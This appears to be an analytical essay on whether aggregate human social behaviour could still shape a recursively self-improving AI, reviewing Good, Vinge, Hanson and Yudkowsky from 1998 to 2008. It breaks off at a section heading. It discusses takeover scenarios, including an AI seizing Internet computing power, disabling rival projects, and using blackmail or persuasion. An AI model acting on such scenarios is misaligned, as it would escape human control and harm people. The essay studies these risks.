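# Whether human society would still shape the course of a recursively self-improving AI

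## What the claim says and what it does not say

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems make better AI systems, which then do that work better. Some writers on AI risk make the indifference claim, which holds that once this process is under way, differences in how human societies behave have little effect on the outcome. Behaviour here means aggregate social behaviour, the combined result of many people's actions, including markets, investment, politics, law, public opinion and institutions. Opponents reply that a self-improving AI would still need money, chips, factories, trade and permission, and that the people who supply these would keep some influence over how fast it improves and in what direction. The dispute dates back to email exchanges in 1998 and remains open in 2026.

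The indifference claim implies that if one self-improving AI, with the same code, hardware and goals, were placed in two different societies, those societies would look much the same ten years later. People in the first might trust the AI, so investors buy it data centres and officials approve its permits. People in the second might fear it, so parliament taxes its computing power, banks refuse it loans and voters want it switched off. If the claim is right, these differences hardly matter because the AI passes through the stage at which they could affect it in a few days or weeks. If the claim is wrong, the first society may end up with a superhuman AI and the second with a stalled project, or perhaps a slower AI that its makers had time to correct.

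The comparison assumes the same AI in both societies. Two real societies that differed this much would be very unlikely to build the same AI, but the claim does not require them to.

### Good's argument and the basic terms

The reasoning behind the claim is older than the dispute. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published it in 1965, in a paper that some date to 1966. The argument of Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs in this order:

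1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows, which leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

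Good did not write out the fourth step, which is that the design step can repeat. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument tacitly assumes this. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, since the first three steps are nearly true by definition. J. Storrs Hall (2007) identifies the difficulty in *Self-Improving AI*. If humans can eventually build an AI that equals them, that AI could then build another equal. This does not imply unlimited improvement. Good starts from a machine already well above human level, which helps his argument, but each round of redesign could still bring a smaller gain than the last.

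The philosopher David Chalmers later gave a more guarded version of the claim: there will be AI, then AI beyond human level, then AI far beyond that. According to LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion*, he qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. An effective worldwide ban would presumably count as a defeater. Chalmers's conclusion can therefore be true even if human politics decides whether this happens at all.

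Good's argument is also about designing machines, not building them. A better chip design still needs a factory, and the argument includes neither factories nor a timetable. Good did not picture his machines as free of society, either. A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had proposed teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any before it. He also expected robots to take orders from people, and he thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. One can accept all of Good's argument and still reject the indifference claim.

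The step from one to the other came largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He stated the claim outright in 2001. In an earlier mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: AI*, he had said that he coined the term "seed AI". The follow-up, *Re: seed AI*, repeats his definition of it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's later *Seed AI* adds that the AI does so without human intervention. But the two sides disagree about whether the process can work without people, and a definition should not settle that. A better definition is an AI designed to understand and improve its own design, which its makers intend as the starting point for more capable versions.

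Recursive self-improvement includes cases where an AI builds an entirely new system instead of editing itself. It becomes an intelligence explosion if it speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. A hard takeoff takes hours to weeks, while a soft one takes years. In a local takeoff, one system or project outgrows the rest of the world combined, instead of growth spreading across the whole economy. Participants in the debate call a fast, local takeoff "foom".

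### Three meanings of "indifferent"

People who say that a self-improving AI would be indifferent to society can mean at least three things.

The claim may mean that economics and social psychology would not help predict the AI's course. On this explanatory reading, someone who knew everything about investor sentiment, election cycles and labour markets would forecast the AI's path no better than someone who knew nothing about them.

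People who say that society would no longer shape the course of a recursively self-improving AI may mean that human action could not change it. On this causal reading, people could vote, strike, invest or legislate differently and the result would be the same. Yudkowsky (2013) comes close to this view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writing that strategies of restraining or punishing AIs are unlikely to succeed in the long run, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI "can end up mostly determining the final outcomes". The qualifiers "mostly" and "in the long run" leave a little room for human influence.

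Or they may mean that the AI does not care about people. The best-known statement of this motivational reading comes from the same paper and is about the AI's goals: "The AI does not hate you, but neither does it love you". The dispute over society's influence concerns the explanatory and causal readings, and neither follows from the motivational one.

An AI can depend heavily on people without caring about them at all. An AI that values only paperclips and runs on rented servers must still pay its bill each month, and it stops if the servers' owner cuts the power. Human action can change its course completely, and an analyst who understands the market for server time can say a good deal about how fast it will grow.

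People could influence an AI even if they had no power over it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a benevolent machine with, at least in potential, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", whose purpose includes fulfilling people's requests. Nobody could tax or unplug it, but it would be built to attend to what people want, so their wishes would shape the outcome in great detail, and two societies with different wishes would get different futures. Defenders of the causal reading mean that people would have no leverage of their own and that any influence left to them would depend on goals the AI already has, but they do not always state this qualification.

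Either the explanatory or the causal reading can be true without the other. If one night-shift engineer can shut the AI down, human action matters enormously, but no theory of markets or crowds will predict what that engineer does. And economics might describe a machine that no human can influence. Yudkowsky put "microeconomics" in his title because an AI deciding where to invest its computing power for the highest return is making the kind of decision economists study. On the explanatory reading, then, the claim must be that facts about human economies would not be useful, though the mathematics of investment may still apply.

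### Before, during and after

The claim concerns only what happens after self-improvement begins. Before then, people decide who builds the first system, when, with how much care and with what goals. They make these decisions inside companies and governments, under the ordinary pressures of money and rivalry. Defenders of the claim accept this, and Good insisted on it from the start. He wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that whether the result was utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would therefore be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly argue in *Intelligence Explosion* that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

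If anything, the indifference claim makes this early period more important because, if it is true, society will have no later chance to correct mistakes. Some evidence people bring against the claim doesn't contradict it. For example, a subsidy or a scandal might determine which company gets to self-improving AI first, but both sides expect society to have that kind of influence before the process starts.

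The two sides disagree mainly about the period when self-improvement is under way but still uses people's chips, electricity and labour. It is hard to say when this period begins. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover everything from cases where humans do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, including cases where the gains fizzle out. Nobody could sensibly defend the indifference claim for cases where humans do almost all of the work, because a walkout by the research staff would quickly halt progress. The claim has to be about some later point, when AI does most of the work and people mainly supply inputs.

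By mid-2026, published research included few AI systems that generate, check and apply their own improvements without human review. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all concern systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, with humans auditing the results and deciding what to deploy. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that the survey cannot establish what happens inside the leading companies, because outsiders see only what those companies publish.

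The length of this middle period matters a great deal. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject, describes a slow takeoff in which people have fifty years to work with AIs as equals, test and retest their programming, and build institutions that promote cooperation. A hard takeoff would be over before a parliamentary committee could hold a hearing. Ord lists speed limits on monthly capability gains and enforced pauses among the restrictions that governments or companies might impose. These are attempts to lengthen the middle period, and they make sense only if society has some influence over AI while it lasts.

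The claim is most plausible in the next period, when the AI can act without human help, but that independence alone does not make it true. A hermit who grows his own food needs nobody, but the police can still arrest him. Similarly, people might still be able to interfere with an AI that no longer needs them, unless it can also resist.

### What the claim needs

Society would stop shaping the AI's course only if four conditions all held. The feedback from each improvement to the next must be strong. It must be local, so that one project pulls ahead of everyone else. It must also not depend on outside inputs, and it must yield physical power. Later critics have mostly disputed one or another of these conditions. Because the probabilities multiply, someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together only about a 41 per cent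 chance.

*Creating Friendly AI* contains an early list of similar assumptions. Yudkowsky sets self-improvement that needs human assistance against self-improvement that is rapid and self-directed, a takeoff of months or years against one of hours or weeks, and an AI that must cooperate within the world economy against one with its own advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule). He calls the more alarming assumptions "conservative" in an engineer's sense, as when a bridge designer plans for heavier trucks than anyone expects. Yudkowsky also considers the very rapid takeoff the most likely outcome, and he needs arguments for that claim because planning for a case is no evidence that it will happen.

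Yudkowsky's 2013 paper illustrates the strength of feedback with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. He says he intends the reactor as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. For AI, the corresponding question is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. If work *w* yields a gain of only log(*w*), reinvesting the gain achieves almost nothing. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908 and the second 6.915. Yudkowsky calls this the "intelligence fizzle". He thinks it unlikely, because evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to modern humans. Economists and others have since tried to put the feedback into equations.

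Any such estimate is a problematic basis for the indifference claim, because an estimate that leaves out society's response cannot show that the response would fail. Yudkowsky asks how fast an AI could improve if it met no obstacles beyond those already present in today's world, and he deliberately leaves out any future monitoring regime. His reason is fair, since otherwise the discussion goes in circles, with one person saying that an explosion does not matter because monitors will stop it and another saying that the monitors do not matter because an explosion is impossible.

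The same reactor shows how delays slow growth. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes rather than faster only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI that must wait for new chip factories is in the slow regime, and each wait involves lenders, planning offices, shipping firms and export rules. Yudkowsky's fast case is an AI that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers. Such an AI might also resist control, which, as he remarks, uranium does not do.

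The claim also assumes locality, meaning that the improvement happens in one place. If thousands of firms and their AIs improve together, each buying from the others, then prices, contracts and laws are part of how the improvement happens. But rejecting locality would not by itself put humans back in control. An economy made up mostly of AIs could have social patterns of its own that matter a great deal, while human patterns matter less each year. A critic who argues for a spread-out takeoff has shown that some society shapes the outcome, but still needs to show that human society does.

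Physical power turns a very clever program into something people cannot stop. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which offered a seventy-two-hour turnaround. It then uses the resulting proteins to build its own molecular factories. The laboratories are businesses that take payment and can refuse an order, so even this scenario involves a human institution at least once. Whether that gives people any real control over the outcome depends on whether someone at the laboratory can tell what the order is for.

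## 1998 to 2001: whether intelligence grows in one mind or in a whole society

The dispute over society's influence took shape in September 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson held an online symposium on the "singularity", a word that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made popular. In a 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The superhuman mind might be an AI, a large computer network, a person very closely linked to a computer, or a biologically improved human. Vinge expected change to come faster than in any earlier technical revolution. The old rules might no longer apply a month or two after the first such mind appeared, or even a day or two, and he thought nobody could know what would come next.

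Hanson (1998) complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about this idea ranged so widely that people rarely examined it closely. He invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. Those three did not take part, but thirteen others did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life.

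In his replies, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress that people understand less well than past advances. Neither point is about speed, so someone could accept both and still think that banks and voters would set the pace. Vinge did have opinions about speed, though. In the email discussion, fifteen posts from which were published (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he rated a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility of no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic views on timing. Yudkowsky became the main defender of such views.

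### More and Benford on needing other people

Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, was sure that human-level AI would come, but he doubted Vinge's predictions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within weeks.

On the first point, More observed that humans already have human-level minds, but cognitive scientists have not yet used theirs to make anyone smarter. An AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of researchers can get a similar effect by dividing up the work. The AI would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. More also mentioned psychological limits that could slow the machines themselves. A sped-up human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning, and it might find other pursuits as interesting as improving itself.

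More's second argument was that a superintelligence would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others" to change the world drastically. As it became part of the economy, it would speed up growth a little, but it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. As evidence, he cited office computers, which businesses had used for decades. Productivity gains had only recently begun to appear, once firms redesigned their procedures around the machines. He expected a "Surge", with progress faster than before but no sudden break.

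The computer example shows how long thousands of firms take to reorganise. It is weaker evidence about how fast one AI could improve its own software, since a program doesn't need to be widely adopted before it can rewrite itself. More's social argument is mainly about the AI's effect on the world, and it is compatible with a machine that becomes very capable very quickly but lacks the means to act for years. He also made an exception for a world where advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrive before superintelligence. Vinge, answering another contributor, wrote that if the world really were sliding towards a singularity, arguments about limited economic returns would have to consider "who (or what)" was getting the return. Slow adoption by human customers would matter less if the AIs' best customers were other AIs.

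Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made a related mathematical objection. A singularity is often a point where some quantity becomes infinite, and Benford said that "a simple resistive term" can always prevent this. Suppose capability *x* grows at a rate of *x*². Starting from 1, it reaches infinity at time 1. Subtracting a resistance of 0.001*x*³ from the growth rate makes almost no difference at first, but *x* then levels off at 1,000. By resistance Benford meant glitches, failures of power and support, and the anger of the people left behind. He thought that anyone who wanted physical power would still have to deal with the rest of humanity.

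But *x* still rises a thousandfold in this example, and almost as suddenly as before. A resistive term rules out an infinite value, which Vinge said he had never claimed. Whether society keeps any influence depends on how strong the resistance is and how early it begins, neither of which Benford estimated. Vinge's only disagreement with him was that superhumans would "soon have their own infrastructure" and would not depend much on everyone else. Vinge did not estimate how soon.

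### Hanson's lessons from past growth

In his symposium comment, Hanson used the historical record to question whether self-improvement would keep accelerating. He thought some readers imagined an engineer that makes itself 1 per cent smarter, then does so again a little faster, and so on until its intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. This works only if each further 1 per cent stays equally hard. Students learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, so extra schooling eventually helps less. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the previous century, but at a steady rate. Computers had helped engineers for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, because the design problems had become harder too.

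On the email list he condensed this into three lessons, which Yudkowsky quoted in full before answering them:

1. People try the easy, big improvements first, which cancels out the advantage that smarter creatures have in making any one improvement.
2. Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no single creature improves itself.
3. Easy, big improvements are very rare, so growth comes mainly from many small ones. Hanson thought that attempts to write AI programs had taught much the same.

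He then asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long series of big, easy improvements to its own design, when experience with similar processes suggested otherwise.

The second lesson matters most for society's influence. If the ability to make progress is spread across millions of people and firms, an AI has to draw on them to progress. Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, took this further in the discussion among Finney and colleagues. He noted that companies build Boeing 747s even though no one person fully understands one. Prices, contracts and writing, he argued, already link human minds into something that can do what no individual could, so in a sense the singularity had already happened. Hanson agreed, and proposed calling a new creature "smarter" if its labour commands higher pay. This measure is convenient for an economist, but it builds society into the definition of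 intelligence, so it would miss an AI that never sold its labour, however capable that AI was.

Three months earlier, Hanson (1998) had worked out the economics in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* His model of world growth starts with the return investors demand. People discount the future by about 3 per cent a year, and they want extra compensation for waiting because they expect to be richer later. With consumption per person growing at 2 per cent a year, they demand a 5 per cent return. Hanson assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that investors capture half of what their projects yield to everyone, so the worst project they fund must yield 10 per cent in total. Total consumption was growing by 3.4 per cent a year, including population growth. At a 10 per cent yield, that growth requires about 34 per cent of the world's capital to go towards making more capital.

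Growth in this model becomes explosive as that share approaches one half, the fraction that investors capture. If it rose to 45 per cent, Hanson's equations would give growth per person of 13 per cent a year, but only if even the worst funded project yielded 32 per cent. To produce such growth, a technology has to improve nearly every kind of capital at once, because when only some projects become very profitable, competitors spend the extra profit racing to be first. Otherwise the slowest-improving input becomes a bottleneck, limiting growth however plentiful the other inputs are. Hanson's list of inputs includes land, energy, trained specialists, legal adjudication and regulatory approval. Even if electricity cost nothing to generate, most of its price would remain, since he says most of it pays for transport. On past trends, he thought the world might reach the fast-growth stage in about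 150 years.

In the paper's model, the growth rate depends explicitly on human psychology. Hanson derives the 3 per cent discount from evolution, in part from the fact that a child carries only half of a parent's genes. An AI that reinvested everything it earned would not discount the future this way. The model also treats the world's capital as a single pool, so it can't represent one project outgrowing everyone else. It describes well what a worldwide explosion would need, but we can't use it to judge whether a local takeoff is possible.

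### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky did not expect economics of this kind to survive. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that most of the complexity in human life comes from how things happened to work out, and that a superintelligence starting over from nothing would keep none of it. Any argument about life afterwards must therefore be one that could be explained to a "blank-slate AI", one with no human assumptions. This is a strong form of the explanatory reading of the indifference claim. It works well against arguments from custom or national pride, but less well against More and Hanson, because scarce energy and the time that experiments take could be explained to a blank-slate AI.

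Yudkowsky also described how a seed AI would grow. Its intelligence depends on its computing power and on its efficiency, or how much intelligence its program gets out of that power. A more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again. If each gain leads to one at least as large, the AI has reached what he calls the "Transcend Point". Before that it stalls. He guessed that the main stall would come while the AI could speed up its existing routines but could not yet design new ones. His precedent was AI researcher Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, whose acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains for itself. Once an AI understood its own architecture, Yudkowsky expected it to quickly surpass human intelligence.

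This was also his answer to More. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human, since it would combine human thought with a computer's speed and precision. Humans have not improved themselves in the same way because they don't wire their own brains. But he conceded that More "could be right", since all humans are roughly equally intelligent and perhaps there is a natural bottleneck at that level. Computing power might also hold the AI back, because it is fixed in the short run and then grows only as fast as the chip industry improves, until the AI can advance the technology itself. With exactly the wrong amount of computing power, an AI might stay at human level for years, though Yudkowsky put the upper limit at ten.

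Yudkowsky treated such a stall as a delay before the same result. But the AI would depend on its owners' hardware for ten years, a long time in which people could inspect it, sell it more computing power or switch it off. His own slowest scenario therefore gives society the kind of chance to influence the AI that his opponents say it would have.

On 8 September Yudkowsky answered Hanson's three lessons. He wrote that human intelligence is a case of "A" being optimised by "B", because evolution improves the brain but the brain does not improve evolution. Even if people took control of their genes, the brain and the process improving it would still be two different things. A seed AI is "C" optimised by "C", because the program improves itself. He argued that nothing in nature works like this, so analogies with past growth are no guide. When Hanson asked what he relied on instead, Yudkowsky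 replied that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it would work. He expected sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks. He argued that each gain in intelligence either is enough to sustain the next or isn't, so progress is either very easy or very hard, and slow improvement happens only when humans intervene or add computing power.

The distinction works against comparisons with genetic evolution, but Hanson's main example was the economy, which does improve itself. People use its products to make better products. On the list, Sullivan made the same point about chips. Engineers use each generation to design the next, and he saw no reason why the next step should be explosive and not merely exponential. In Yudkowsky's notation, the economy is also "C" optimised by "C", yet at the growth rate Hanson gives it doubles in about twenty years, so a process can sustain itself and still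 be slow. A seed AI would differ in that its loop might run inside one machine without waiting for anybody else, and Hanson had asked whether that is possible.

Yudkowsky did not consistently hold that history is no guide, either. In the same message he pointed to the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, and described the history of AI as a few big successes among many useless failures. These examples count against Hanson's third lesson. But he also mentioned speech recognition, which had improved slowly as computers became more powerful, and that looks much more like Hanson's picture. Neither man had counted cases systematically.

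The reply partly answers Hanson and partly shifts the burden of proof. It gives a reason to trust the historical record less, and so to take a wider range of speeds seriously, but it does not show that the fastest speeds are likely. On 14 September Hanson said he would be persuaded by an account of how productive past investment in hardware and software had been, what exactly would change, and how that change would produce much faster growth. Yudkowsky had named a change but had no figures for the returns. Still, the lack of an argument in economists' terms is not evidence that growth would be slow.

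The same gap appeared on 18 September, when Hanson examined an argument Yudkowsky had published about Moore's law. In that argument, human-level computers take over chip research and need two years to double computing speed. Running twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast hardware improved, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback, and that AIs would also gain from better thinking, nanotechnology and quantum computing. But he admitted that he had only "the good amateur's grasp" of nanotechnology and relied on the engineer Eric Drexler for the claim that fast construction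 was possible. This admission is significant because fast construction would free an AI from human suppliers.

### Ideas that arrive faster than society absorbs them

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested how both sides could be partly right. He wrote on 7 September that once computers do most of the world's thinking, laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society can adopt them, because existing technology and "natural human conservatism" would slow adoption. He called the result "social shear". Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, others would hang back, and a third group would try to hold society together.

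Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long limited economic growth. He allowed that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their current pace, the economy's doubling time might fall to about two years. Growth would then be ten times faster than in 1998, but Hanson doubted that this was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario.

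His point about absorption is good evidence against a sudden jump in the whole economy, but weaker evidence that society would keep its influence. In the past, inventors needed customers, lenders and trained workers, so slow adoption held them back too. If the people or machines pushing ahead could supply one another, slow adoption elsewhere would only widen their lead. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also commented at the symposium, asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. Because new projects need specialists from many fields, he guessed that the minimum was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. He was thinking of human specialists. An AI that could copy itself and learn each field might greatly reduce that number. Much of the dispute depends on how far it would fall, which is an open question.

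### *Creating Friendly AI*

By June 2001 Yudkowsky had turned his picture of a seed AI into a set of design assumptions. *Creating Friendly AI* is about how to build a "Friendly" AI, one that benefits people and stays benevolent as it improves itself. His table of assumptions includes an AI that must work within the world economy, which is close to what More described. This situation offers some safety, because even an AI with bad goals has reason to cooperate, and somebody can always shut down the first version. Once an AI has its own nanotechnology, its designers cannot count on bargains or threats to restrain it.

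Yudkowsky favoured designing with the more powerful AI in mind because it would put more lives at stake. An AI that controls traffic could affect a few million people, while one with nanotechnology could affect billions. On a strict calculation, he wrote, a 0.1 per cent chance of the second should weigh as much as certainty of the first. That reasoning would hold even if More were almost certainly right about what will happen.

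Yudkowsky forecast an extremely rapid takeoff, but he mostly referred readers to his other writings on seed AI for the reasons. By default, he assumed that a single seed AI would become superintelligent and obtain nanotechnology as quickly as physics allows. Later in the book, he addressed the fear that only the rich would benefit from a singularity. He wrote that a Friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own", and he thought the benefits could be limited to the rich only if the singularity were slow.

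In Chapter 6, on policy, society has a good deal of influence before the takeoff. Public approval of AI would speed it up relative to other technologies and might help non-profit projects catch up with commercial ones. Approval of Friendly AI among academics would make any given project more likely to take safety seriously, which would matter more if many projects were about equally advanced. Public hostility would slow AI down but have little effect on the growth of computing power.

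Rivalry could affect the takeoff itself by changing how much care goes into the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky considered a "controlled ascent", in which the AI pauses its self-improvement so that its programmers can check it. He wrote that a project with a shorter lead over its competitors has to make this ascent faster, or a less careful project will overtake it. If computing power became so abundant that cheating on safety gave a real advantage, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. Vinge had imagined something similar in 1998, with two states spying on each other's military AI programmes and taking greater and greater risks in the final hours.

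Yudkowsky opposed regulation. He expected a legislature or a committee of distinguished scientists to enforce whatever sounded most plausible, such as unbreakable rules of obedience like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought such rules would not work. He also thought a court could not check whether a programmer had followed a good theory. He compared this to a law requiring well-organised code, which would produce code that only looked well organised. In his view, a review board would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and it might do more harm than good by forcing its ideas on the others. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project's work.

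He thought relinquishment, an agreement not to develop AI at all, was practically impossible. He argued that humanity is not united enough to give up a technology, and he suggested that advocates of relinquishment first try to rid the world of nuclear weapons. As computers became more powerful, AI would come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and eventually of a lone hacker. His alternative was "selective support", choosing the technology one wants to come first and helping it along. This can do some good without a political majority.

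Yudkowsky objected to a ban on AI because he expected it to have large, harmful effects. He thought it would considerably slow AI relative to computing power, drive projects out of public view and give the lead to people less likely to care about safety. The eventual takeoff would then happen on faster machines. If he was right, political decisions made years before the takeoff could change both its speed and the AI's goals.

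## 2006 to 2013: one AI against the world economy

Yudkowsky doubted that a ban on AI could work, because a few people could defeat it. In 2006 and 2007, in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection on threats to civilisation, he developed this into a general argument about how many people a safety plan needs. In his terms, a unanimous strategy fails if one person or a small group refuses to go along. A majority strategy needs most of some large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to do a specific task.

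He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. He thought majority strategies sometimes succeed, but only for people who have decades to build a movement. He thought a local strategy was usually best, because raising 100 million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics. He applied the same reasoning to technologies. One well-funded group can speed up a technology, but slowing it down takes a majority, and stopping it tends to take everyone.

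A majority strategy for AI assumes that the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and that a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. Yudkowsky compared this to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do only limited harm. Ordinary law works well enough in that situation. A legislature could make researchers report how they keep their AIs Friendly, or punish those whose AIs do damage, and a few failures would not be fatal.

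A hard takeoff would remove the first of those assumptions. Yudkowsky described a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold. This requires that the first AI across could wipe out humanity if it were hostile, and could stop hostile rivals if it were Friendly. He gave three examples:

- An AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, and rival projects are so few that none catches up in time.
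- Two AIs are nearly level, but one cracks protein folding three days earlier and gets nanotechnology six hours earlier. It then disables its rival's research.
- An AI takes over the computing power of the Internet, keeps other AIs out, and uses economic dominance, blackmail or persuasion to hold back other projects.

In these cases a small group that builds one AI correctly has done enough. A well-behaved majority achieves nothing if it finishes second.

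Yudkowsky also said that whether a single defector could cause a global catastrophe with AI is a fact about possible designs, which people can no more decide than the speed of light. His own examples don't support this. The number of rival projects depends on investors, governments and secrecy. An AI that might dominate if it had no competitors could be one of many if fifty projects were close behind it. The damage the first AI can do therefore depends on its design and also on its surroundings, over which people have some influence.

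One early review of the book, Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), called some of the chapter's claims about speed implausible but said the argument needs only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on how fast the AI improves. That seems right about who wins, since a company could secure a decisive lead even over ten years. But ten years would give courts, competitors and voters time to respond, so speed still matters a great deal to the indifference claim.

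Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump partly because of the sudden rise of early humans, which he had also cited in 1998, and partly because an AI might absorb a large amount of extra hardware. He imagined a promising demonstration attracting another 100 million dollars of venture capital, which would buy a thousand times as much computing power. In that case, investors would have caused the jump. He thought sharp jumps were the most probable outcome but admitted that he could not calculate this from a confirmed theory. If no jump came, he thought people should be able to switch to a majority strategy. But he also said that such a strategy takes decades, so it may come too late if nobody has started on it before then.

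### Why rewriting a mind might differ from reinvesting a profit

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff at length on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in 2008, mostly in November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts, a later live debate and other material.

Yudkowsky's case starts from what he called optimisation, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Someone who shuffles the parts of a car at random will almost never get anything that travels, while an engineer can reliably build something that does. Natural selection also optimises, but much more slowly. Yudkowsky argued that in both cases the process doing the optimising hardly changes. For example, people invented science using much the same brains as the first farmers.

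A firm that reinvests its profits can buy better machines and hire more engineers, but the people who think of its next improvement still have ordinary human brains. An AI that rewrites its own design could improve the part that does the thinking, and would then approach the next problem as a better engineer. Yudkowsky had relied on this difference in 1998. Now he tried to explain what could make an AI's growth sudden, and he named four main sources.

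A cascade happens when one improvement makes a different one possible. Farming allowed regular trade, which led to records of debts and so to writing. A cycle repeats the same step, using each output as the next input. Yudkowsky's example is a worker who turns a potato and an hour's labour into a potato clock, sells it for two potatoes, and starts again. An insight is abstract knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Recursion happens when an improvement makes the improver better at finding further improvements.

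Yudkowsky gives an example in which recursion fails. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. Suppose this makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and the extra speed lets it search for more optimisations in the same time. On a simple linear assumption, the total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and levels off at 25, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before. EURISKO was more deeply recursive, since it could revise even the rules it used to revise its other rules, but it also stalled. Yudkowsky thought this was because it lacked insight. If so, an AI would need to be good at finding improvements as well as able to rewrite itself, and neither program shows how good it would have to be.

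He added a fifth source, "magic", meaning methods that a smarter mind would find and people today cannot imagine. Victorians who tried to picture the future thought of flying machines but not nanotechnology. The possibility of such methods is a good reason to be less confident about any upper limit on what an AI might do, but it gives little reason to expect a particular speed, because there may also be obstacles that nobody has imagined.

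Hanson questioned whether changes to a mind's design deserve a category of their own. He said that much of history consists of people learning to deliberately change things they once had to take as given, and that each such change makes it easier to improve everything else. Yet the overall growth rate has rarely shifted. He also thought that a few insights help almost everywhere, while a great many help with only one narrow problem. Yudkowsky wrote that economists do not ask where discoveries come from, but withdrew the remark after Hanson and a commenter pointed him to existing literature on the subject.

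The underlying disagreement is about what holds progress back. If the main obstacle is the fixed design of the human brain, an AI that can redesign its own mind removes it. But if progress mostly requires experiments and thousands of small discoveries, a better mind still has to do that work or get the results from someone else. Yudkowsky's account of evolution and brains shows that technology improved while the human brain stayed much the same, but not how much faster technology would have improved with a better brain.

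In June 2008, before the main debate, Yudkowsky objected that it made no sense to predict the same economic growth whether the next great invention was a self-improving superintelligence or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He accepted that his own comparisons could support only qualitative predictions. Hanson answered that he did not claim growth would be the same for any invention. He also complained that Yudkowsky relied on a new and untested theory, while Hanson's estimate used ideas that social scientists had checked over many years.

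### Engelbart, cities and ideas that leak

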